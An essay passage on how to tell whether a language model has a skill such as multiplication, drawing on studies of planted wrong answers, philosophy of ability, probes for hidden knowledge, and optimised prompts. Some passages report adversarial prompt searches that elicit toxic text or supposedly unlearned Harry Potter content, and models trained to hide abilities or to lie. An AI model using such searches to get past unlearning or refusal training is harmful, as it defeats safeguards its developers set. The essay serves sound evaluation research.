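We can't learn much about multiplication from these failures. The models Wen and colleagues tested are among the best at mathematics, yet they miscopied strings of zeros and ones.

### Prompts that ask a question and supply an answer

Many real prompts contain both a problem and a proposed answer, such as "What is 4,738 × 2,916? A colleague got 13,816,018." If the model prints that wrong number, it probably copied it. If the colleague had given the correct answer, 13,816,008, and the model printed that, nobody could tell from the output whether it had multiplied, checked the colleague's figure or just copied it.

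Planted wrong answers help separate these possibilities and are also useful more generally as a control. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) planted wrong answers in multiple-choice questions for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and had four options each. Ni picked 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. For each one, Ni planted the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose.

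Without a planted answer, the model got about 1% of these questions wrong. When the prompt included a bare note saying that the answer was, for example, B, the error rate rose to between 10.9% and 21.7%, depending on the note's position. When the note came with a persuasive false argument, the rate was between 40.4% and 67.2%. Nearly all the wrong answers were the planted ones.

The error rate varied widely with the details of the note. A bare note caused the most errors when it came just before the model answered, while a note with a false argument did so when it came before the question. A hedged note from "another participant", placed after the options, gave an error rate of 6.6%. A confident note from the "session organiser", with a false argument and placed before the question, gave 90.0%.

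This model could answer these questions but often printed the wrong answer anyway, so copying a planted wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

Ni also used 100 less stable questions, which the model had answered correctly in three to five of the seven trial runs. On those it first got right, the model then erred 27.6% of the time when given a bare wrong note, 40.2% when given a false argument, and 5.2% when given no advice. On those it first got wrong, it gave the right answer 80.2% of the time when given a bare correct note, and 21.4% when it tried again without one. Anyone who supplied the answer and then marked the output would have given the model credit for many questions it usually got wrong on its own.

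Notes changed the model's answer less often, whether it was right or wrong, when the prompt already contained a worked solution. When Ni put the model's first solution back into the prompt, followed by the note, a bare wrong note overturned only 1.9% of the correct answers, but a bare correct note also fixed only 23.3% of the wrong ones. Correct answers were about as well protected when Ni attributed the same solution to another participant. This suggests that most of the effect comes from having a worked solution in the text, whoever the prompt says wrote it.

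These figures come from one model, which wrote only two to four sentences of reasoning before each answer. Results vary widely between models. Ni cites a comparison by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Models may also respond differently to an open question with an eight-digit answer than to a choice among four options.

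### Checking an answer without finding it

A model that rejects a planted wrong answer may have solved the problem and compared the results, but there is often a shorter way. The digits of 2,916 add up to 18, so it and all its multiples are divisible by 9. The digits of 13,816,018 add up to 28, so it isn't divisible by 9 and can't be the product. This check rejects the colleague's figure without finding the right one. It would miss 13,816,098, which is also wrong but divisible by 9.

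Some models, by contrast, can solve tasks better than they can check them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to find the exact step at which a student's solution went wrong. The models struggled even when the prompt included a correct solution.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) scored solving and rejecting separately. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid problem and a version made impossible by a changed value or assumption. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang later told four models from one provider that a problem might be flawed and asked them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. A model can reject more wrong answers just by rejecting more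 answers overall, so a test of checking also has to include right answers.

Scoring only the final answer can hide whether a model checked the steps it was given or solved the problem itself. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the opening steps of a solution and had the model continue from there. Another model marked only the final answer. A model that spotted the error and one that ignored the opening and started again would have got the same mark for the same answer.

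A planted answer that is nearly right also gives away much of the solution. A model that corrects 13,816,018 to 13,816,008 has changed one digit and kept the other seven, so its output is weaker evidence that it can multiply than if it had produced the same number when given only the question.

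## What it means to have a skill

Whether a model can multiply depends partly on what "can" means. Anybody with a ticket can win a raffle, and an accountant can multiply, but only the accountant has a skill. Philosophers, who usually call a skill an ability, have long argued about what distinguishes the two cases. They mostly had people in mind, but much of their arguments applies to language models too.

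### Luck and possibility

On the simplest theory, someone is able to do something if it is possible for them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Abilities* describes a counterexample that the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave in 1975, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. The hit was possible, but he can't repeat it, so he lacks the ability. If the simplest theory were right, every success would prove an ability, because whatever happens is possible.

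The other counterexample uses a pack of cards. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black on request, since every card is one or the other, but he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. Possibility works differently. If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. A model that answers every multiplication question with a random eight-digit number is in Kenny's position. It is able to print one of the 90 million eight-digit numbers on request, and the product, 13,816,008, is among them, but it isn't able to print the product on request.

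Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, agrees that luck doesn't amount to ability. If Maria will hit the target by luck on her next throw, it doesn't follow that she is able to hit it. David Boylan accepts this for the present and the future, but holds that if Maria hit the target yesterday, she was able to hit it. Santorio suspects that grammar distorts our judgement about the past, because verb forms that describe a completed event can make "was able to" imply that the event took place. Similarly, "the model was able to give the product" may mean only that it once printed the right number.

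We therefore learn very little about a model's ability from the claim that there is a possible situation in which it prints 13,816,008. Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin, illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would print the five tokens "13", ",", "816", "," and "008" about once in 3 × 10²³ runs. So there is a possible situation in which it answers the multiplication question correctly, and another for every other question, yet it has hardly any abilities.

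Choosing a prompt that makes a model print a correct answer is no better evidence of skill than waiting for the model to print it by luck. For every possible result of next week's lottery, there is a prompt that tells the model to copy that result. One of these prompts will make the model print the winning numbers, but that doesn't mean the model can predict the lottery.

### General and specific abilities

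A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet can serve right now. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she can't serve right now, but she hasn't lost the skill. Philosophers say she still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability.

The same can happen to a model. Suppose a model multiplies well when it writes out the steps, but a tester allows it only ten new tokens, as Bolton and colleagues did. The model has the general ability but can't use it under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output of some kind before a user sees it. The model can still produce such output, although the model and filter together can't.

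Someone can also have a specific ability without the general one. Kevin, a character in Harding and Sharadin's examples, has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised the right label for every vase his employer will ever show him, he can do that job, even though he couldn't judge a vase he had never seen. A model that has memorised the products of a few hundred pairs of numbers is in the same position.

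People who say that a model can multiply usually mean that it has the general ability. The bare question gives the model an opportunity to use that ability, whereas the copy prompt only gives it an opportunity to print 13,816,008.

### Succeeding when one tries

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis, which has roots in David Hume's work of 1748. On this theory, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. By this definition, Kenny's darts player lacks the ability because he would miss if he tried, and a sleeping accountant can still multiply.

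The theory that being able to do something means you would do it if you chose or tried to has counterexamples in both directions. Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to because he can't bring himself to choose it. In the other direction, a good golfer may try an easy putt and miss. It is then false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, yet she surely has the ability. Defenders reply that the theory is about specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that stroke, and that she kept the general ability.

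Christopher Peacocke tried to fix the first problem by also requiring that the person's trying be a real prospect, one we couldn't safely rule out. But suppose the man's aversion is a mood that comes and goes unpredictably. While it lasts, his trying is still a real prospect, yet he is unable to take the sweet.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, replaces the single conditional with a proportion. On this "success view", an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate:

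modal success rate = relevant situations in which she intends to do it and does it / relevant situations in which she intends to do it

The darts player's success rate is close to zero even though he hit one bullseye, and the golfer's is high even though she missed once. If we hold the aversion to red sweets fixed, Lehrer's man never intends to take one in any relevant situation, so he doesn't have a high success rate either.

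The modal success rate covers possible situations, most of which never happen. An agent's record of actual attempts, which Jaster calls the track record, is only evidence of that rate. A model that has answered every multiplication question correctly so far may still have a low modal success rate if those questions happened to be easy.

Jaster's theory refers to intending rather than trying because trying is arguably itself an action. A theory based on trying would have to explain the ability to try as trying successfully whenever one tries to try, then explain the ability to try to try in the same way, and so on without end. Wanting doesn't work either, because someone who is able to dance and wants to may still not dance if she wants even more to sleep.

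Ability also comes in degrees, and Jaster distinguishes two kinds. Reliability (*R*) is the share of relevant situations in which the agent succeeds. Achievement (*A*) is how well she does it, for which Jaster's simplest version takes the average quality of her performances. A toy formula combines them:

*SR* = (*m* × *R*) + (*n* × *A*)

The weights *m* and *n* depend on what matters to the person who asks. For example, Qwen3.5-2B got most of the three-digit by three-digit products in Bolton and colleagues' test wrong, but its errors were small on average. An accountant would set *n* to zero and judge the model poor at multiplication. Someone who wants rough estimates would put most of the weight on achievement and might judge it good.

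### Which situations count, and who decides

On Jaster's view, the relevant situations depend on the context in which someone ascribes the ability. When we ask whether a woman with a broken leg can dance, we may be asking whether she has learned how, and then we ignore the leg. If we are asking whether she can dance tonight, we consider only situations in which her leg is broken.

For a model, the natural choice is to hold its parameters fixed and vary the questions. But a model needs other things to print anything, such as a prompt, a way of splitting text into tokens, and a way of picking the next token. Harding and Sharadin count all of these as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects his vases. They use "the model" to mean only the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one, which they admit is largely a convention. Their rule is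 that anything that stays the same across all tests of a model may count as part of it.

Whoever makes the claim has to decide the rest and should say what they decided. Harding and Sharadin ask testers to specify the questions and what counts as success, and to choose questions like those the model will be given in use. If a model will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies, a test of its sorting should contain many of them. For the claim that a model can multiply four-digit numbers, the relevant situations would be all 81 million ordered pairs, in ordinary wording. How many pairs a tester has to try is a separate, statistical question.

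But a tester can't be free to choose any situations they like. If the only relevant situation is the pair 4,738 and 2,916 with the copy prompt, the success rate is 100%. Including all the other pairs doesn't solve this, because a tester with a calculator could write a copy prompt for each one, and a model that copies well would nearly always be right.

Jaster's definition excludes these successes if the model doesn't intend to multiply, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey reserves the word "ability" for agents, and Harding and Sharadin note that most people think current models aren't agents. But Santorio points out that we also say steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. On Santorio's account, "able" requires only that some state of the subject be enough, in suitable background conditions, to cause the result.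 An expert's intention to throw is enough for a hit if no gust of wind interferes, while a beginner also needs luck. This account applies to models whether or not they are agents. But it leaves open whether a prompt that contains the product is a suitable background condition, and if it is, a model that copies the product from the prompt counts as having the ability.

### Harding and Sharadin's account of trying

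According to Harding and Sharadin, most people who test models assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. For example, Kevin might reliably pick out forged vases only because he sorts vases by condition and all the forgeries happen to be in worse shape.

If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and the user asks for 23 + 34, the model can print the correct answer without adding the numbers. Real tests have gone wrong in similar ways. BERT, an older language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

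Harding and Sharadin therefore revive the conditional analysis in a form that suits models. They count a model as able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying" for convenience, and say their definition does not require the model to be trying in the ordinary sense.

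To find out whether a model is trying, they propose a test with two conditions. The output must change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and it must stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Here is the test applied to the running example, with a copy prompt modelled on the one about 57:

| Prompt | Change 2,916 to 2,917 | Reword the prompt | Likely explanation |
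|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 4,738 × 2,916?" | output changes | output stays | multiplying |
| "Whatever I ask, print 13,816,008. What is 4,738 × 2,916?" | output stays | output stays | repeating |
| "Whatever I ask, print a random eight-digit number. What is 4,738 × 2,916?" | output changes | output changes | guessing |
| Optimised prompt | no factor to change | output usually lost | unknown |

The first row describes a model that really multiplies. Its new output doesn't have to be correct, because a model can attempt the multiplication and get it wrong. In the second row, a tester can confirm the explanation by changing the number in the instruction and checking whether the output changes to match.

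The test can't be applied to the optimised prompt, because the prompt contains no factors to change. Such prompts are also brittle, and an output that depends on the exact punctuation fails the second condition if we count punctuation as irrelevant to multiplication. Either way, the test gives no reason to think that the model was trying to multiply.

Copying is harder to rule out when the tester writes a new copy prompt for each pair of factors. When a factor changes, the tester changes the number in the prompt, and the output changes too. Changing "Repeat" to "Say" leaves the output the same. Both conditions literally hold, but the tester, not the model, responded to the new factor. Harding and Sharadin's broader advice, which covers this case, is to look for a change that should produce different outputs under the rival explanations. A planted wrong answer is such a change, since a model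 that is repeating will print it.

Since the account requires only that *some* background conditions work, a tester may search for the prompt wording that suits a model best, as long as the model is trying under that wording. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples in a prompt make the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They also think that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries and leaves the ability in place.

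### Objections to the account

The problem in Lehrer's red sweets example arises here too. Suppose that training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. We would probably say that it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some practically available action that would lead to success if the model tried it. They measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. This helps in principle, but in practice it is hard to tell a lost skill from a hidden one, especially in models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide one.

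The definition also has a logical gap. If a model is only ever asked for poems, it never tries to multiply, so it is trivially true that it succeeds whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin's test procedure mostly avoids this problem. The tester discards the outputs that weren't attempts and checks whether the model reliably succeeds in the rest. They advise caution if only a narrow range of questions is left, because a model that attempted only the easy products could get a perfect score.

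No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that produce the same output for every possible prompt, such as "genuine" understanding of language and a very good sense of which words go together. For multiplication, the difference may not matter. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had stored all 81 million products could count as able to multiply four-digit numbers, though many people would hesitate to say so.

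In some tasks, such as translation, no change is irrelevant, because any change to the text changes the task. It can also be unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out a memorised answer. And because different explanations can fit the same behaviour, Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may sometimes have to look inside the model. These limits on the test hardly affect arithmetic, where everybody agrees on which changes matter.

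### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how she uses it. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to abilities in general. Kevin, an expert on vases, may misjudge one because he is distracted or the light is bad, but he is still an expert.

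Someone who has to give 4,738 × 2,916 at once, without paper, will usually fail, but that doesn't show that they can't multiply. A model that has to answer in ten tokens is under a similar constraint. If the person has a pencil and the model has to answer immediately, comparing their answers shows little about which is better at multiplication. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair test may need different conditions for each participant, a point they credit to the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who made it about comparing species.

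Harding and Sharadin apply the same reasoning to comparisons between models. They disagree with HELM, a large evaluation project that used the same prompts for every model. HELM's researchers argued that prompts are part of how users behave, so a model that needs special wording is worse for users. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do and what people can do with it are separate questions. Both sides have a point, but Harding and Sharadin's approach seems right for deciding whether a model has a skill.

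Someone who claims that a model is competent can explain away any failure by blaming the conditions. A tester can also keep changing the conditions until the right answer appears, then count that as competence. The requirement that the model be trying is meant to prevent the second abuse. The account's only protection against the first is that a claim of competence needs at least some conditions in which the model succeeds.

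### Answers that a model ranks first but almost never prints

A model can also hold a correct answer that it hardly ever outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases using about 1,700 factual questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess.

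Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer they had collected for a question with every wrong one, then calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. A share of 1 means perfect knowledge of that fact. They scored answers in two ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of printing the answer, or of printing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. They trained the probe on different facts from the ones they tested.

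To get the candidate answers, they sampled 1,000 from the model for each question and had another model mark them. If the true answer wasn't among them, they added it. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of printing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
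| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model was more likely to print the correct answer in three of them, while the probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples.

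The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not printed it once in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

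Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose answers. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, and choosing whichever of the 1,000 samples the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. When they added the true answer to the samples wherever it was missing, the figure was 32.0%. Copying the supplied answer can't explain this result, because the list also contained wrong answers and nothing marked which one was true.

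It is less clear that the model itself has an ability. Gekhman and colleagues built the probe, and the model can't use it when answering questions. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than recalling it, and on the success view picking and recalling are two abilities with two success rates. The experiment also used only one wording for each question. Another wording might have produced some of the missing answers, a possibility that Harding and Sharadin's "some background conditions" allows for.

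A tester who suspects that Gemma has hidden knowledge might search for a prompt that makes it print "Volvo Buses". As with the date of the Titanic, finding one would be little evidence that Gemma has that knowledge, because a search for a prompt that makes it print "BMW Group" would probably succeed too.

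## Why a printed answer does not show the skill behind it

### The argument, step by step

People rarely spell out how they get from a printed answer to a skill. For the multiplication example, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Some prompt makes the model print 13,816,008.
2. 13,816,008 is the correct answer to 4,738 × 2,916.
3. Therefore the model can work out 4,738 × 2,916.
4. Therefore the model can multiply four-digit numbers.

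Steps 1 and 2 are true for almost any model that follows instructions. Step 3 doesn't follow from them, because step 1 mentions only the number, not the question. The number 13,816,008 is also the answer to 3,454,002 × 4, to 13,816,007 + 1, and to infinitely many other questions. If step 3 followed, asking the model to copy the number once would show that it can work out the answers to all of them.

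The problem is easier to see with yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Any chat model will print "yes" or "no" on request, and one of those is the correct answer. If printing a correct answer were enough to show that a model could work it out, then any chat model could settle the hypothesis.

Step 3 becomes reasonable if we strengthen step 1 so that the prompt asks for 4,738 × 2,916 and supplies no part of the answer. The main other explanations for a correct answer are then luck and memorised text.

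A model can get one product right without being able to multiply in general. In the test by Bolton and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B got about a quarter of the three-digit by three-digit products right when given only the question. A tester who tried only one of those would have wrongly concluded that it could multiply three-digit numbers.

### A prompt for every question, or one prompt for all of them

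The argument also gets some of its appeal from two claims that sound alike. Write *a*(*x*) for the correct answer to a question *x*, *G*(*c*) for what the model prints after the prompt *c*, and *c* + *x* for the prompt *c* followed by the question. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The two claims are:

- For every question there is a prompt that yields its answer: ∀*x* ∃*c* : *G*(*c*) = *a*(*x*)
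- There is a prompt that yields the answer for every question: ∃*c* ∀*x* : *G*(*c* + *x*) = *a*(*x*)

Showing that each question has some prompt that makes the model print the correct answer is different from showing that one prompt works for every question. In the first case, the prompter can look at the question, find the answer, and then write the prompt, whereas in the second, the prompter has to settle on the prompt before seeing the questions.

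Suppose a prompter tries three multiplications in three ways. The first is to write a separate copy prompt for each question. The second is to put "Repeat: 13,816,008" in front of all three questions, and the third is to put "Work out this product:" in front of all three. A model that copies well and can also multiply would print:

| Question | Separate copy prompts | Same copy prompt each time | "Work out this product:" each time |
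|---|---|---|---|
| 4,738 × 2,916 | 13,816,008 | 13,816,008 | 13,816,008 |
| 6,152 × 3,407 | 20,959,864 | 13,816,008 (wrong) | 20,959,864 |
| 7,305 × 8,264 | 60,368,520 | 13,816,008 (wrong) | 60,368,520 |

The separate copy prompts and the plain instruction give the same outputs. But a model that can't multiply would still get all three products right with the copy prompts, because the prompter worked them out. With the plain instruction, it would probably get none right.

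For nearly every model that copies well, any question with a short enough answer, whatever the subject, has some prompt that makes the model print the correct answer. People who say that a model can multiply usually mean something much stronger, that one prompt works for every multiplication question. Bhargava and colleagues measured something closer to the first claim. Their definition of a controllable model lets the prompter pick a new prompt for each pair of starting text and target, so even a perfect score would not show that any one prompt works for more than one pair.

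One way to cheat on the stronger claim is to list all the answers in a single prompt and tell the model to look up the right one. This could work for three questions, but it becomes impractical when there are enough of them. A table of the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers would take more than 120 million tokens, even with each pair listed once and each product stored in three tokens, and today's chat models can't take in a prompt that long.

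### How much an output should change your mind

We can also ask how strongly an output supports the claim that the model has the skill. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the output is if the model has the skill with how probable it is if the model lacks it:

likelihood ratio = Pr(output | skill) / Pr(output | no skill)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the output is equally likely whether or not the model can multiply, so seeing it doesn't change our estimate. To update a probability using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, we turn it into odds, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, and turn the result back into a probability. For example, a 10% chance that the model can multiply is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111.

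The table gives this calculation for the three prompts from the start, assuming a 10% chance before the test that the model has the skill. **All the probabilities are invented** to show how the calculation works.

| Prompt | Chance of the correct product with the skill | Chance without the skill | Likelihood ratio | Chance of skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy prompt | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 10% |
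| Optimised prompt | 0.97 | 0.95 | about 1.02 | about 10.2% |
| Bare question | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | about 99.9% |

Models that can and can't multiply copy equally well, so a correct answer to the copy prompt doesn't change the probability that the model can multiply. For the optimised prompt, the figures are the chances that a search for a working prompt succeeds. The chance is set slightly higher for a model that can multiply, since the correct answer may be a little easier to elicit from it, but printing that answer still raises the probability by only 0.2 percentage points. A correct answer to the bare question is stronger evidence, because a model that can't multiply would almost never print the right eight digits.

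The chance that a model without the skill prints the correct product matters most here, and it is easy to forget. A correct product looks convincing because a model that can multiply would print it in response to any of the three prompts. For the optimised prompt to raise the probability that the model has the skill to 50%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9, which means the search would have to succeed on only about 11% of models that lack the skill.

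A correct answer to the bare question is also weaker evidence if it could have another source. If there were a 1% chance that a model without the skill would print the product anyway, perhaps because the service uses a hidden calculator, the ratio would fall to 90 and the final probability that the model has the skill to about 91%. With the figures in the table, a wrong answer to the bare question would lower that probability from 10% to about 1%.

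### A search needs the answer first

A search for an optimised prompt can't discover an answer, because the score it maximises can't be computed without already having that answer as the target.

Suppose nobody could work out 4,738 × 2,916. Someone could still take each of the 90 million eight-digit numbers and search for a prompt that makes the model print it. If short targets are as easy to reach as the earlier experiments suggest, most of these searches would succeed. The searcher would then have tens of millions of prompts, each producing a different answer, and no way to tell which answer was right.

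Search programs will also optimize for false targets if they are scored on them. Batorski and colleagues had models answer school arithmetic word problems and searched for irrelevant-looking prompts that made the answers even, prime or smaller than ten. These prompts usually worked better than direct orders such as "Always pick a prime number".

Some searches don't use the correct answer, so they give better evidence. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 about Harry Potter, using prompts that forced it to begin its reply agreeably but contained no information about the true answer. They got 57% of the Harry Potter responses this way, and 50% from a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. Since the search had no access to the answers, the model must have supplied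 them.

A search for one prompt that improves a model's answers across a whole task also needs an answer key, but only for the practice questions. The finished prompt can then be used on questions outside the key. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), one model rewrites a smaller model's prompt. Before each rewrite, it sees every practice question the smaller model gets wrong, with its correct answer, and every one the smaller model gets right.

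In whole-task searches, the correct answers may not matter much. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, gave the optimiser wrong answers, for example by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the true answers to arithmetic problems. Across three sets of problems, including graduate-level science questions, the resulting prompts did not score significantly worse on test questions than prompts made with the correct answers. Most of the comparisons with enough runs to be informative had about an 80% chance of detecting a large drop, so they could have missed a modest one.

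Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to show the reasoning or to avoid concluding "unknown", and rarely learns anything from a particular question. By contrast, in a search for 13,816,008, changing the target changes what the model prints.

### "A search can only find what is already in the weights"

A defender of searched prompts might object that the search changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, unchanged. They might conclude that if the model prints the product, the product must already have been in the weights, and the search merely brought it out.

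The prompt itself carries information. In principle, there are enough two-token prompts to give every eight-digit number its own, and Cherepanova and Zou used prompts of twenty tokens.

The best test of the objection comes from research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether soft prompts can reveal if a model still knows what it was supposed to forget. They used questions about invented writers, so a model could know the answers only if it had been trained on them. For two Llama models, they compared the original, a version trained on the answers, and seven versions trained on the answers and then put through different kinds of unlearning.

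Chen and colleagues kept each question fixed and added freely chosen vectors after it. A program adjusted the vectors for up to 3,000 rounds until the model gave the target answer, and doubled their number if it failed. The average number of vectors needed was:

| Version of the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the answers | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the answers | 2.95 | 3.21 |
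| Trained, then made to forget (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences within either family was statistically significant. The numbers varied a lot from question to question, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, the Llama 3 model that had never seen the answers needed slightly fewer vectors than the one that had. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 rounds, one or two vectors were enough for every answer on every version.

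They also searched for prompts that produce strings of random characters, which cannot have been in the training data. A single vector was enough for strings of 150 characters, and ten vectors were enough for more than 400, both far longer than an eight-digit product. The weights therefore contain a general capacity to turn prompts into text, which is not evidence that any particular string was stored in them.

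The objection is stronger in two cases. The first is when the prompt is made of words. Word prompts are less powerful than soft prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest they might be better suited to checking what a model knows, though they leave the question open. The second is when the output is much longer than the prompt. The weights must then have supplied part of the output, so Schwarzschild and colleagues compare the two lengths to test for memorised text.

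### Are true answers easier to reach than false ones?

A better objection is that a search may reach correct answers more easily than wrong ones. If a model can partly work out the product, a search might find a prompt for the correct answer, 13,816,008, in fewer rounds or with fewer tokens than for the wrong answer, 13,816,018. That difference would be evidence that the model has some of the skill, since a model that can't multiply should not show it.

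To find out, a tester needs matched wrong answers, which are false answers of the same length and form as the true one. For 4,738 × 2,916, the test could work like this:

1. **Choose the wrong answers first.** They should have eight digits, split into the same number of tokens as 13,816,008, and be about the right size. They should also end in 08 and be divisible by 9. One such number is 13,816,908. Otherwise the true answer might win only because the model can estimate or has learned a rule about last digits.
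2. **Run the same search for every answer.** The starting prompt, maximum length, number of rounds and number of restarts should all be the same.
3. **Compare the results.** The tester records the shortest prompt and the fewest rounds for each answer and checks where the true answer ranks.

If the true answer is easier to elicit than each of 19 wrong ones, luck alone would produce that result once in 20 times. The likelihood ratio is then at most 20, which it reaches if a model with the skill always ranks the true answer first. Starting from the same 10%, the probability of skill could rise to about 69%, or to about 92% with 99 wrong answers. A prompt found by search could then be useful evidence, but only because of the comparison with wrong answers.

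The matching matters because searches succeed more often on some texts for reasons unrelated to truth. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, Cherepanova and Zou's search worked for 81% of the threats and other toxic sentences tested, 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 35% of the sentences from corporate emails. Success was lower on sets of text that were less predictable to the model, although there was no clear trend for individual texts. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, increasing the prompt length from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

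Even one-word answers can differ in how readily a model prints them. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that was told to lie about whether statements were true. The model was much more likely to start its reply with "False" than with "True", because it tended to put filler words before "True". Checking only the first word would have made this habit look like a difference in how well the model lied.

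For questions with answers in prose, another model can write the wrong answers. *CiPO* (2026), a method for making reasoning models forget facts, includes instructions for writing a plausible answer that changes all the facts, gives no hint of the original and is no longer than it. A tester would need to require equal length instead, since it is easier to make a model print a shorter answer.

No published study appears to have run this control, which compares searched prompts for true answers with searched prompts for matched wrong ones. The second objection is therefore untested, and true answers may turn out to be somewhat easier to reach. Until somebody measures the difference, a searched prompt for a correct answer deserves about the weight it has in the second row of the invented table.

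A few existing results come close. Bhargava and colleagues compared true next words with random tokens, but the comparison wasn't matched because the model already favoured most of the true words. Chen and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed the model, and the models that knew the answer had no clear advantage. They also trained a classifier to tell from the vectors whether a search had used a model that knew the answers, but it did not generalise to the models that had gone through unlearning. Melamed and colleagues could distinguish optimised prompts from ordinary ones by a model's internal activity, but that shows only what kind of prompt the model received.

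Schwarzschild and colleagues did compare true answers with false ones, but without a search. They measured the probability Llama 2 gave each answer to a question about Harry Potter. True answers were clearly more probable than false ones, and a gap remained after the unlearning. A tester can check whether a model favours the true product in the same way, by giving it the bare question and comparing the probabilities of 13,816,008 and 13,816,908. This takes far less computation than twenty searches, and the prompt contains neither number.

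## Testing one fixed prompt on many new inputs

Comparing a true product with matched wrong ones tests a model on a single multiplication, but evidence that it can multiply four-digit numbers in general has to come from many pairs. The standard way to get it is a test of generality, which checks whether one fixed prompt succeeds on new inputs. It has three rules:

1. Keep the prompt the same for every question, apart from the question itself.
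2. Draw the questions at random from the task, and leave out any that helped in choosing the prompt.
3. Score every question drawn.

### Why the test needs all three rules

The first rule excludes a separate copy prompt for each product. It should also cover the limit on reply length, the way of picking tokens and the program that extracts the answer, because a tester who changes any of these between questions can favour the model.

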